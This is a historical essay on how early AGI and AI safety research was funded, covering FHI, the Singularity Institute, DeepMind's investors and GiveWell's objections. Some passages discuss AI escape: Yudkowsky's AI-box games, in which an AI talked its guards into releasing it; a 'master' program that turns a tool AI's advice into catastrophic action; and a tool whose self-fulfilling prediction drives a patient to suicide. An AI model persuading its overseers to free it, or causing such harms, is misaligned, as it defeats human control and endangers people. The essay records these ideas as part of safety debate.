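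It also recommends hiring on contracts of two or three years. Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people. It offered perhaps 30 percent of its hires the chance to stay on. FHI once estimated that a two-year postdoctoral post cost about $200,000, so at that rate it spent more than $600,000 for each person it wanted to keep, although the others also did useful research. Sandberg thinks the short contracts attracted people who loved the work and put off careerists. They must also have put off people with families or debts, because researchers bore much of the risk even though the institute wanted secure funding for itself.

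In 2005 Bostrom had neither a reputation nor a list of donors for a new institute, and Oxford's name was a large part of what he could offer the people he hired. An institute that already had both might not need a university. FHI's group on AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage the technology, built up its reputation and donors at Oxford, then left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent charity.

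## How could a person make a living from this work before 2012?

Before 2012, most people who wanted to work on AGI or AI safety earned their living from something else, usually commercial software or an established academic subject. A few lived on donations to the Singularity Institute. From 2010, investors also paid for some work, mainly by people trying to build AGI. Between them, Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom took all these routes. Goertzel was once Legg's boss, Bostrom wrote with Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky helped Legg's company find its first big investor.

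### Goertzel and the software business

Goertzel began research on general intelligence at about 16. After his doctorate in mathematics, he taught in several university departments in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to Muehlhauser, and then went into the software industry. His company Webmind had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. By comparison, the Singularity Institute had four full-time employees in 2011. After Webmind, he worked through Novamente, which did narrow-AI projects for customers and used some of the work to develop his AGI design.

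This gave Goertzel complete freedom over the design, which he had been refining since about 1996, but much less over which parts to build. In 2010 he estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40 percent of it. He compared this to having 40 percent of a brain, which would not do 40 percent of what a whole brain does. Apart from the core infrastructure, they had mostly built what Novamente's customer projects needed rather than what he would have chosen as a basis for AGI.

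He also estimated that doing the job properly would cost about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years, by which time he expected to have an "AGI toddler". This would cover hardware, an office and 33 people, including about 15 programmers for the AI and its infrastructure, at an average of $130,000 a year each with overheads. He thought he could do it outside the United States for as little as $10 million. He had spoken to a number of people who could afford this, and many were interested but not confident that he would succeed. He thought that if they asked an AI expert at their local university, the expert would probably say that human-level AI was centuries away. He concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik to attract funding, but he didn't have the money to build one.

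One anonymous reader of Goertzel's budget was "actually quite glad" that he was short of funds, because nobody had solved the problem of Friendly AI and a self-improving system might end the world. Goertzel answered that he had never seen a rigorous argument for this. He was still an adviser to the Singularity Institute when he set out his disagreement at length in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). AGI and AI safety shared a small circle of supporters, but by then people on one side could see funding for the other as a disaster.

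### Legg and the return to university

Legg, a New Zealander trained in mathematics, began as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. According to TIME, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and decided there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He explained his reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. If computing power and data both grew exponentially for decades, people would have a strong incentive to find learning algorithms that could use them. By the 2020s, a machine could train on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

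Legg took the forecast seriously enough to leave his career. In 2003 he started a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines a perfect method of predicting what comes next with a search for the actions that bring the most reward. No real computer can run it. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, defined intelligence as the ability to do well in a wide range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The measure is incomplete because an environment's simplicity depends partly on which theoretical computer one uses to describe it, and Legg found no uniquely right choice.

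Theory of this kind suited a field without money. A student could do it without a team of programmers, and examiners could judge it as mathematics whether or not they expected anyone to build an AGI. Even so, Legg gave up an engineer's salary for several years and had no permanent job at the end of them. According to a notice that estropico (2009) posted for one of his talks, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, then became a research associate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London. The prize would have lasted less than seven months at the $1,500 a month that the Singularity Institute paid a few of its fellows. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* mentions a postdoctoral post in finance at the University of Lugano, so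 the Swiss grant may have paid him to work on markets rather than AGI.

### Yudkowsky and the donors

Yudkowsky had left high school to teach himself. He published his first essay on superhuman intelligence at 17 and was 20 when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. He could not apply for posts like Legg's because he had no degree. The charity did not require one, and it paid him first through grants and later through a salary.

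He had more intellectual freedom than the other three. His *Plan to Singularity* appeared in January 2000, and by September he had declared large parts of it obsolete. Between 2000 and 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. It would have been awkward for a researcher to reach that conclusion while under contract to build a self-improving AI.

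He could also use methods that no academic department would have recognised. In 2002 he twice played an AI trying to talk a human "gatekeeper" into releasing it from confinement, and both gatekeepers let it out. The games cost little and illustrated how a clever enough system might persuade its guards to release it, but two games between acquaintances are very weak evidence about machines.

In February 2011 the institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. He had been planning such a book since 2003, when he hoped it would attract talented people to the institute. The plan was reasonable for a charity short of recruits, but it depended on donors paying an AI researcher to write about how to think. Donors also questioned his salary in public. Ough writes that Yudkowsky was outside academia until he published with Bostrom, so for about a decade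 few academics had any professional reason to read him.

### Bostrom and philosophy

Bostrom had also left school to study at home, but he went on to take a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, followed by postgraduate degrees in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2003 he had a postdoctoral fellowship in philosophy at Oxford.

Philosophy was a good place to study the distant future because it has few fixed limits on subject matter. In 2003 Nick Bostrom published an argument in *Philosophical Quarterly* that we might be living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. Philosophers could treat this as a new version of Descartes's evil demon, and the argument's connection to powerful computers did not hurt his career. He had been writing about existential risks since 2001, and he later became known for the example of an AI that is told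 to make paperclips and converts the Earth into paperclip factories.

Bostrom earned this freedom through years of study and work that philosophers would recognise as philosophy. He still lived modestly. In 2006 he and Anders Sandberg, one of his first employees at FHI, both lodged in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time. Bostrom had the main bedroom and collected the rent, and Sandberg had what he called a "silly little room".

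### Interns and visiting fellows

People with no academic record could try to get a short-term position at the Singularity Institute. In 2008, these positions included Google-funded internships on OpenCog, which involved work on AGI, not safety.

The Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought people in to help with the institute's own work, mostly in return for room and board. Fellows who came to work on AI safety lived with staff whose interests were broader. Michael Vassar, for instance, was planning a panel of well-known experts to interpret the research on confusing subjects such as diet, partly to show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world.

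For a few people, the programme and the internships led to proper jobs. Amy Willey Labenz, the intern who uncovered the 2009 theft, became chief operating officer within months. Luke Muehlhauser came as a visiting fellow in 2011 and became executive director before the end of the year. Both rose quickly because the institute was tiny and badly needed managers. Their cases are also the easiest to trace, since a fellow who went home after three months and took an ordinary job would have left little record. The institute could not have hired many people.

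### "Funding safe AGI"

In 2009 Legg argued in a blog post, "Funding safe AGI", that the Singularity Institute was supporting AGI in the wrong way. As he understood it, the institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of being safe. He thought relying on a single, highly constrained project meant "almost certain failure".

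He proposed that the institute become a parent organisation, "a kind of AGI VC company", modelled on venture capital firms, which invest in many start-ups and expect most to fail. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and pick up new ones, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the institute would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

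Backing several teams raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each of ten teams had an independent 5 percent chance, for example, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent. This is a reason to back several teams if every success is good. But someone who believes that an unsafe AGI would kill everyone has to count an unsafe success as the worst result, and backing ten teams makes that more likely too.

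The two sides disagreed about whether safety work could wait. Legg thought it mostly had to. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so an abstract analysis of how to make one safe would be very shaky. He called this a "chicken and egg issue". In the same interview, he still called AI his number one risk for the century. His argument is strong because it is hard to write safety rules for an unknown machine, but it depends on having enough time between the first serious progress and the first dangerous system, and on the leading team being willing to stop and use that time.

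Legg had thought about how that could go wrong. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The last of his 43 slides was a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which Wood found alarming enough to write up separately.

Goertzel's proposal was also far beyond the institute's means. Its income in 2009 was about an eighth of what he wanted for one team for a year. Anyone who wanted to fund several AGI teams needed investors.

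### DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. Hassabis had top honours in computer science from Cambridge and a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to Legg (2014), in *From academia to industry*, they intended to combine machine learning with what neuroscientists know about the brain to create agents with general intelligence.

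According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), Hassabis's professors doubted his plans for AI, especially his wish to pursue them in a company instead of a university. He went ahead because he wanted a research environment that universities did not offer. In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, he describes a place designed for research from the start, with experts from many disciplines and plenty of computing power, and compares it to Bell Labs, the telephone company laboratory. Legg told Patel that DeepMind could take on bigger projects with bigger teams than many academic groups. A university grant might have supported a few researchers on a defined problem for a few years, but hardly a company-sized team whose goal most reviewers thought absurd.

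DeepMind's first large investment came through people connected to the Singularity Institute. A book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to make the connection, and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

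Demis Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Peter Thiel. At a party in Thiel's house, he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Thiel invited DeepMind's founders back the next day. He later invested about $2.25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). The founders insisted on London, so Thiel had to overcome his strong belief that nobody could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley.

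Thiel invested about nine times as much in DeepMind as the Singularity Institute's staff said he had given them in the past year. This does not mean that he cared more about building AGI than about making it safe, because an investment, unlike a gift, can pay for itself many times over. But it shows how much more money became available once AGI was something he could own part of. He was also unusually easy to convince. Goertzel's prospective backers first had to accept that AGI was possible, while Thiel had been supporting a charity based on that idea for more than four years. Hassabis's academic record probably also helped.

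Even $2.25 million would have paid for Goertzel's 33-person team for less than six months, so DeepMind had to keep raising money. Elon Musk also invested. Jaan Tallinn, who also donated to the Singularity Institute, has said that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, by late 2012 Thiel would not invest any more because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer could understand the objection to the price but found it bizarre that anyone would consider DeepMind too mainstream in 2012.

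Hassabis disliked fundraising. He was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but in January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for around $500 million, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), published by USI, Legg's old university. The founders no longer had to look for investors, but they gave up a good deal of control over a technology that one of them considered the century's greatest risk.

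### Did investors pay for capability first?

Critics objected at the time that investment in AGI companies mostly bought progress towards AGI, whatever the founders thought about safety. A LessWrong post, *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, responded to the $15 million that another AGI start-up, Vicarious, had raised from the foundation Good Ventures and Thiel's venture capital firm Founders Fund. In the post's hypothetical scenario, this investment would set off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money paid for basic work on AGI capabilities, it would buy about 1,500 person-years of work at $100,000 a year. Any team that showed something like progress could then easily raise more. The post described this as one of the worst possible outcomes. Its point about incentives was sound, because investors can see when a product improves but have no comparable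 way to see that a disaster was prevented.

When Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said it was hard to judge. He agreed that the company had accelerated capabilities, but thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. Researchers often find that someone else is about to publish the same idea, and DeepMind had nothing to do with ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped attract investment to the field. On safety, he said the company had always had an AGI safety group, had published on the subject for years and had lent it some credibility.

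This reply is only partly convincing. Legg also told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, three years after it was founded, so for most of its time as an independent company its safety group can't have been much more than Legg and anyone he could interest in the subject. That fits his 2009 plan, which kept safety in the background until a team made serious progress. It also means the critics were right about the order of spending.

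Career concerns and culture contributed to the delay, as well as money. DeepMind's first safety recruit believed in the work and had already published on AGI safety, but would take the job only part-time because he feared that dropping all capabilities work would damage his career. He did so even though DeepMind was offering a salary from a well-funded employer, which safety researchers had lacked for a decade. Legg had told LessWrong in 2011 that the biggest obstacle was cultural rather than financial, and that the serious study of AGI risks would remain fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

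### Who could not take these routes

People with families to support had the most obvious difficulty. Goertzel budgeted for salaries close to the market rate because many of the experienced programmers he needed had spouses, children and homes. His average of $130,000, including overheads, was more than seven times what a visiting fellow on the full stipend would have received in a year. A 25-year-old with no debts could spend a few months on room and board to try the work, but a 40-year-old software engineer with a mortgage would usually have had to work on AI safety in the evenings.

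Knowing the right people also helped a great deal. Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all belonged to the Extropians, an online community of people who hoped to use technology to transcend human limits, and DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through a conference for people with similar interests. A capable researcher who had never heard of these groups, or who found them off-putting, would not have known there were any jobs to ask for.

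Established AI researchers had the technical skills that the field most lacked, but they couldn't move into AI safety by any of the routes without risking their reputations and grants. Legg and Yudkowsky had less to lose, because Legg had left industry before he had an academic reputation and Yudkowsky never had a university career.

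## Why did philanthropists hold back?

The charity evaluator GiveWell left the fullest record of a careful adviser turning down AI safety. Between 2010 and 2012 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky repeatedly agreed that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, but each time declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. He doubted that the institute had the right team and that its work would help even if the danger was real. GiveWell mainly advised other donors, so it was withholding a recommendation rather than a grant.

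### The blog post of 2010

GiveWell focused in 2010 on areas such as international aid, but in his post on its blog that year, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still did not think a gift to the institute would do much good.

He explained why in the comments. A reader asked how even the best charity for people alive today could match one that slightly reduced the risk of extinction. Karnofsky accepted the point as literally stated, and said that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 percent would deserve a lot of investment. But he had discussed many such projects and was not convinced that any would have a worthwhile effect. It also bothered him that the arguments for giving would have sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved.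 His complaint was fair, because donors cannot tell good charities from useless ones using an argument that supports every charity with the right mission.

### Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky also worried about falling for "Pascal's mugging", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a stranger asks a passer-by for $10 and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion (10¹⁵) lives. The passer-by is almost certain that this is a lie. But if there is a one in a trillion chance that it is true, the $10 saves 1,000 lives on average, which no real charity can match. If the passer-by lowers the estimate to one in a quadrillion, the stranger can promise a thousand times as many lives. Nobody can reliably tell such tiny probabilities apart, so anyone who simply follows the arithmetic will pay whoever makes the biggest promise.

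Karnofsky objected to investing based on a story with no serious evidence behind it, merely because he could not think of a probability small enough to rule it out. He did not object to small probabilities themselves, and said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that voters accept very long odds. In some swing states, a single vote has about one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be reasonable. A one-in-ten-million chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is an expected reduction of one in a billion, and Beckstead believed a lifetime of effective donations could achieve that. He added that someone who cannot put a number on a probability may still be sure it is above some low threshold. Karnofsky answered that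 he could not comfortably place the institute's chance of success above any threshold. He granted that someone confident it exceeded 0.01 percent would reach a different conclusion.

Beckstead's figure is less impressive if only people alive today count, because one in a billion of about seven billion people is seven lives. A donor who gave $100,000 over a lifetime to a charity that saved a life for every $5,000 would save 20. The case for reducing existential risk therefore depends on counting future generations. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) quoted Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the expected loss from extinction is more than 10¹⁶ lives. On that estimate, reducing the risk by one in a billion would save 10 million lives in expectation, and reducing it by one in ten trillion would save 1,000. Karnofsky had been bothered that with numbers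 this large, the result depends almost entirely on the size of the future, whatever the merits of the charity.

The calculation also assumes that the donation helps. Another reader of the blog asked what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk ended up causing the end of life. If a project is about as likely to do harm as good, a larger future does not make it a better use of money.

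Karnofsky's objection to arguments from tiny probabilities was sound, but it applied more to the institute's supporters than to the institute. Its staff told him in 2011 that other people might make such arguments on their behalf, but that they did not. They thought the probability of a large effect was not tiny. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met did argue from an infinitesimal chance of success, and that for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them.

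### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them he accepted many of their most controversial views. He agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk, and that a friendly one would be "astronomically beneficial" if somebody could build it first. But the staff had no immediate plans for more money, so he saw nothing to recommend to new donors. He asked whether the institute was a "hold", meaning that current donors should carry on, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

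The lack of a plan was a good reason not to send the institute new donors, who would want to know what their money would buy. Even Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors, said three months later that it seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the institute had since implied that it could use more, but had shown no interest in giving him details. This was a little harsh, since the institute's strategic plan of August 2011 had listed what it would do with another $500,000 a year.

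Karnofsky knew little about AI research, so he looked at how better-informed people had reacted to the institute's arguments. The famous ones mostly ignored them, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed, for much the same reasons he did. Many impressive people spoke at the Singularity Summit, but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission and its ability to carry it out. The institute's staff named Peter Thiel and Tallinn as supporters, and added that Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team.

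Neither Thiel nor Tallinn was an AI researcher, so their support was not expert opinion. But many AI researchers avoided discussing AGI to protect their careers, so their silence does not necessarily mean they had dismissed the danger. The AAAI panel of 2008–09 is better evidence for Karnofsky's view, because its members discussed the danger and were mostly sceptical.

He also saw few impressive achievements. The institute had no patents or commercially viable inventions, and its publications were in philosophy, which he considered of doubtful relevance. He did not think making AI safe required any of these things. But he thought that if the staff had rare insight and ability, they should have been able to turn them into something outsiders would recognise, and that trying to do so would have tested their opinion of themselves.

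The staff replied that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, might have been impressive, but he had decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were now trying to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge useful for building any AGI could help somebody else build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested that they apply their insights in harmless areas, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed, but said they were still discussing it among themselves.

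The institute's fear followed from its beliefs, but it meant that donors could not distinguish a team that was keeping its discoveries secret from a team that had none. The institute had also been inconsistent about secrecy, since it had supported the open-source project OpenCog. But Karnofsky's alternative was unrealistic. Speech recognition had taken Dragon Systems fifteen years, and the institute was tiny. Tallinn also objected on principle. He compared AI safety to the search for a cure for a terminal disease, and thought it made no sense to demand that the cure be useful for something else.

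### The exchange with Tallinn

Karnofsky said at the end of the interview that talking to Tallinn might help change his mind. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, exchanged emails until 24 June, and agreed to publish the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits", and as a lifelong programmer he vouched for the staff's intelligence. He also wanted them to build practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AGI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

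Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet or even the computer existed. He expected people working with computers to outperform people alone in one field after another, including the study of intelligence. By the time anyone could build an AGI, researchers would have much better tools for thinking about it, and could quickly redo everything the institute had done.

Tallinn compared their situation to defusing a bomb and said nobody should sit and wait. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and thought Tallinn was assuming too much. In Amodei's view, there might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and the actions that seemed likely to defuse it might set it off.

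Tallinn gave at least a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive within two decades, and Karnofsky said this did not sound unreasonable. Karnofsky also did not think that a powerful AI would be harmless. The two spent most of their exchange discussing a hypothetical system that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI".

Karnofsky imagined an AGI that would work like Google Maps, which compares possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. The user would state any goal, and the AGI would predict and score the outcome of each possible action, then report the best one without carrying it out. He therefore saw no need for a theory of friendly goals. He agreed that such a system would be enormously dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but he thought such a user would ignore research on friendliness anyway.

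Tallinn replied that the arrangement was unstable. A programmer would only need to add a simple "master" program that repeatedly requested the best next step and took it. For example, the program could query which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competing groups would also be under pressure to remove delays, including the time a system spent waiting for a human.

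Tallinn tried to state what someone would have to believe to consider the institute's work nearly worthless. They would have to be at least 99 percent sure that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, but perhaps close enough. He thought it most likely that narrow AI would make the institute's work obsolete before any AGI appeared.

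The case for donating also rested on a chain of assumptions, and Tallinn was right that such chains are weaker than they look. The institute's theory would matter only if AGI turned out to act on its own goals, if nothing made the theory obsolete, if the developers used it, and if it was correct. If each condition has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 6 percent. This is far too high to be a Pascal's mugging, so a donor could have accepted many of Karnofsky's doubts and still given money to a team they trusted.

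Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed about philosophy and how people would behave, rather than about computer science. This was somewhat at odds with his earlier request for endorsements, since a famous computer scientist would have had no special authority on either subject.

### The tool AI objection

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long essay on LessWrong, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". By then GiveWell was willing to consider any kind of charity, but it still did not plan to recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with this conclusion, though he took sole responsibility for the arguments.

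He first imagined that the institute had built an AGI, had a formal argument that its goals were friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check that argument. Even then, he put the probability of catastrophe above 90 percent, because complicated plans usually fail without feedback and this one allowed no trial run. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still find errors in security proofs or discover that the formal definition of security was wrong. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but argued that not trying was worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. This argument assumes there is no safer way to build an AGI.

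Karnofsky thought AGI could take a safer form, which he now called "tool AI". A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a goal, given the available data. An agent then performs the action, while a tool explains it to the user. Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no wants, and so no reason to deceive anyone. He thought it could even help researchers work out what friendly goals are and test them before anyone built an agent. He believed that nearly all existing software could work this way. The institute had published practically nothing on the idea and seemed to assume that an AGI must be an agent. He therefore judged its approach more dangerous than ordinary software development. He expected its work to have no effect, but thought any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely.

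Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, argued that the distinction between tools and agents sounds simple in English but is hard to program. No program can check every possible action, so a tool that solved hard problems would have to invent shortcuts. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that improved on such work would have to do much more than look up a route. It would have to do original research and write its own code.

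The explanations would also cause trouble. Users might be unable to check a tool's reasoning if it recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer. If programmers told it to prefer plans that users would understand and predict correctly, it might make self-fulfilling predictions. In one example, which Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that the builders of a tool would need the same specialists as the builders of an agent to foresee such failures.

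He also denied that most software waits for human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, without anyone approving each action. Developers involve people only when their advice is worth the cost and delay. This was his best argument, because anyone could check it in 2012, and AI companies have since built agents that act on their users' behalf.

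It weakens Karnofsky's prediction that developers would normally settle for tools, though it does not refute his claim that tools are safer. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent would not bother with friendliness theory either. But a company might release an agent because its customers want one, and still welcome a method for making it safer.

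Yudkowsky also defended the institute's silence on tool AI. He pointed out that prominent AI researchers had proposed many different solutions, and that none of those he listed had thought tool AI the obvious one. This is a reasonable excuse for 2010 but a less convincing one for 2012, because Karnofsky had discussed the idea at length with one of the institute's main donors in 2011.

Karnofsky's last objection to the theory was that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, which he also considered more than 90 percent likely. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was not betting on one theory and wanted to employ experts who could work out which research would remain useful. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission called for a more impressive team, because it gave donors fewer specific results to check.

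Thus in 2012 he objected to the institute and its theory, and hardly at all to the cause. He mentioned the familiar doubts about whether AGI was near and how powerful it would be, but said he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections. He called reducing global catastrophic risks a "relatively high-potential cause" and planned to investigate it further.

### Doubts about the organisation

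In the rest of the essay, Karnofsky questioned the institute's competence. He thought it avoided tests of its ability, although its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational. He had read and enjoyed most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but pointed out that someone can write well about basketball without being any good at it. He wanted evidence such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training rather than on AI or the theory of making it safe.

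Karnofsky also questioned the endorsements again. He had found no public statement in which Thiel or Ray Kurzweil, the two famous names people mentioned to him, agreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suspected that both men might support the institute because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute had few impressive endorsements, and said it had not tried very hard to get them.

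Karnofsky also saw the 2009 theft as a major failure of hiring or internal controls. A comment on Muehlhauser's reply describes an accounting and finance student with a similar concern, who looked for an outside audit of the institute's accounts, found none, and said he would never give to an organisation without one.

Muehlhauser did not dispute much of the criticism of past management. After reading a draft of the essay, he agreed that its complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment below it, he wrote that the institute had lacked basics such as a donor database and proper expense tracking, all "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that "money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those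 things". This is strong evidence, because a director seeking donations has a strong reason to blame a lack of money. However, he also had a reason to criticise his predecessors' work, since doing so made his own reforms look better.

Karnofsky thought that, for the time being, withholding money would do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to use a donor-advised fund, an account held by a charity, from which the donor can recommend grants later. Their money would then be available for a better organisation. But Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that took AGI safety seriously, depending on how he counted. Muehlhauser argued that reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because a new group would have to find its own donors and staff. A LessWrong reader asked Karnofsky what sort of organisation would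 pass his test, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years. Without a good answer, donors could not tell how long they would have to wait.

### What the institute changed

Most of the management reforms began in autumn 2011, so the May 2012 essay cannot have caused them. The interview that February may have helped, though Muehlhauser credited expert advice and ordinary management books. The essay did lead the institute to explain itself better. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both answered at length within a few months.

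The institute's later changes were also consistent with the criticism. Besides selling the Summit and getting its accounts reviewed, it moved its rationality training to a separate organisation, a move it had been planning before the essay appeared. By 2013 it was also spending more of its effort on the work its donors thought they were funding. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next task was to describe open problems in Friendly AI, while his colleagues organised research workshops.

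Karnofsky kept talking to Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, but when they discussed existential risk in January 2014, they still disagreed about how to define the cause (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). Karnofsky was interested in global catastrophes generally and did not want to draw a sharp line around those that might end humanity. He became much more favourable to AI safety only later.

### Other donors

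Almost no other funder recorded its reasons, and many were probably never asked for money. In October 2013, when the institute was thirteen years old, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that it was "trying out grant writing to see if that works". This suggests that few foundations had received a serious application from it.

Muehlhauser thought the cause was hard to sell because the danger lay beyond most people's time horizons, was hard to picture, and reminded them of science fiction and apocalyptic religion. He also thought the strategy for reducing AI risk was complicated and uncertain, whereas a donor can easily understand how bed nets protect people from malaria. This is plausible, but it is a fundraiser's impression rather than a survey of people who declined to give.

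At least one other potential funder probably knew Karnofsky's arguments. He thanked Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation Good Ventures with her husband Dustin Moskovitz, for commenting on a draft of the 2012 essay. He noted that the people he thanked did not necessarily agree with him.

GiveWell was too unusual to represent philanthropists in general. Karnofsky spent two years on the question, read most of what the institute's supporters recommended, and published his reasons. A typical foundation officer would probably have read no further than the name "Singularity Institute". GiveWell had also built its reputation on charities with measurable results, so it was likely to be stricter than a donor like Thiel, who was used to backing risky start-ups. Its refusal shows that someone could take the danger seriously and still have good reasons not to give. The refusal cannot explain why the institute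 was short of money in its first decade, because GiveWell published nothing about the institute until 2010.

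## What brought in large funders between 2012 and 2017?

Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy made the subject a major priority in 2016. Both acted after well-known AI researchers had begun to discuss the dangers in public. Few had done so by 2012, when GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. Yearly spending on AI safety grew from about $1.75 million in 2014 to perhaps $10 million in 2017. But Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of the period, $30 million, went to OpenAI, which spent most of its effort on making AI more capable.

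### MIRI and effective altruism

The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013 and made technical research its main work. According to Open Philanthropy, it had spent several years before that mostly explaining the problem of AI safety to the public and to influential thinkers. Its research, which it called Agent Foundations, used mathematical logic to study how a highly reliable AI should reason.

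MIRI's income grew slowly, from about $1 million in 2012, excluding the Singularity Summit and its sale, to about $1.6 million in 2015. Some of the increase may have come from the publicity that AI risk received in 2014 and 2015 rather than from the new research. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky wrote that MIRI had dealt with some of his 2012 criticisms, especially its lack of focus, but he counted this among the smaller reasons for his change of view.

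The effective altruism movement took shape in the same years. Two of its main organisations gained full-time staff in 2012: 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. The name "effective altruism" spread in 2013. People in the movement were already looking for neglected problems, and some were willing to change jobs to work on them. Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that by 2016 most organisations working on AI risk had connections to the movement.

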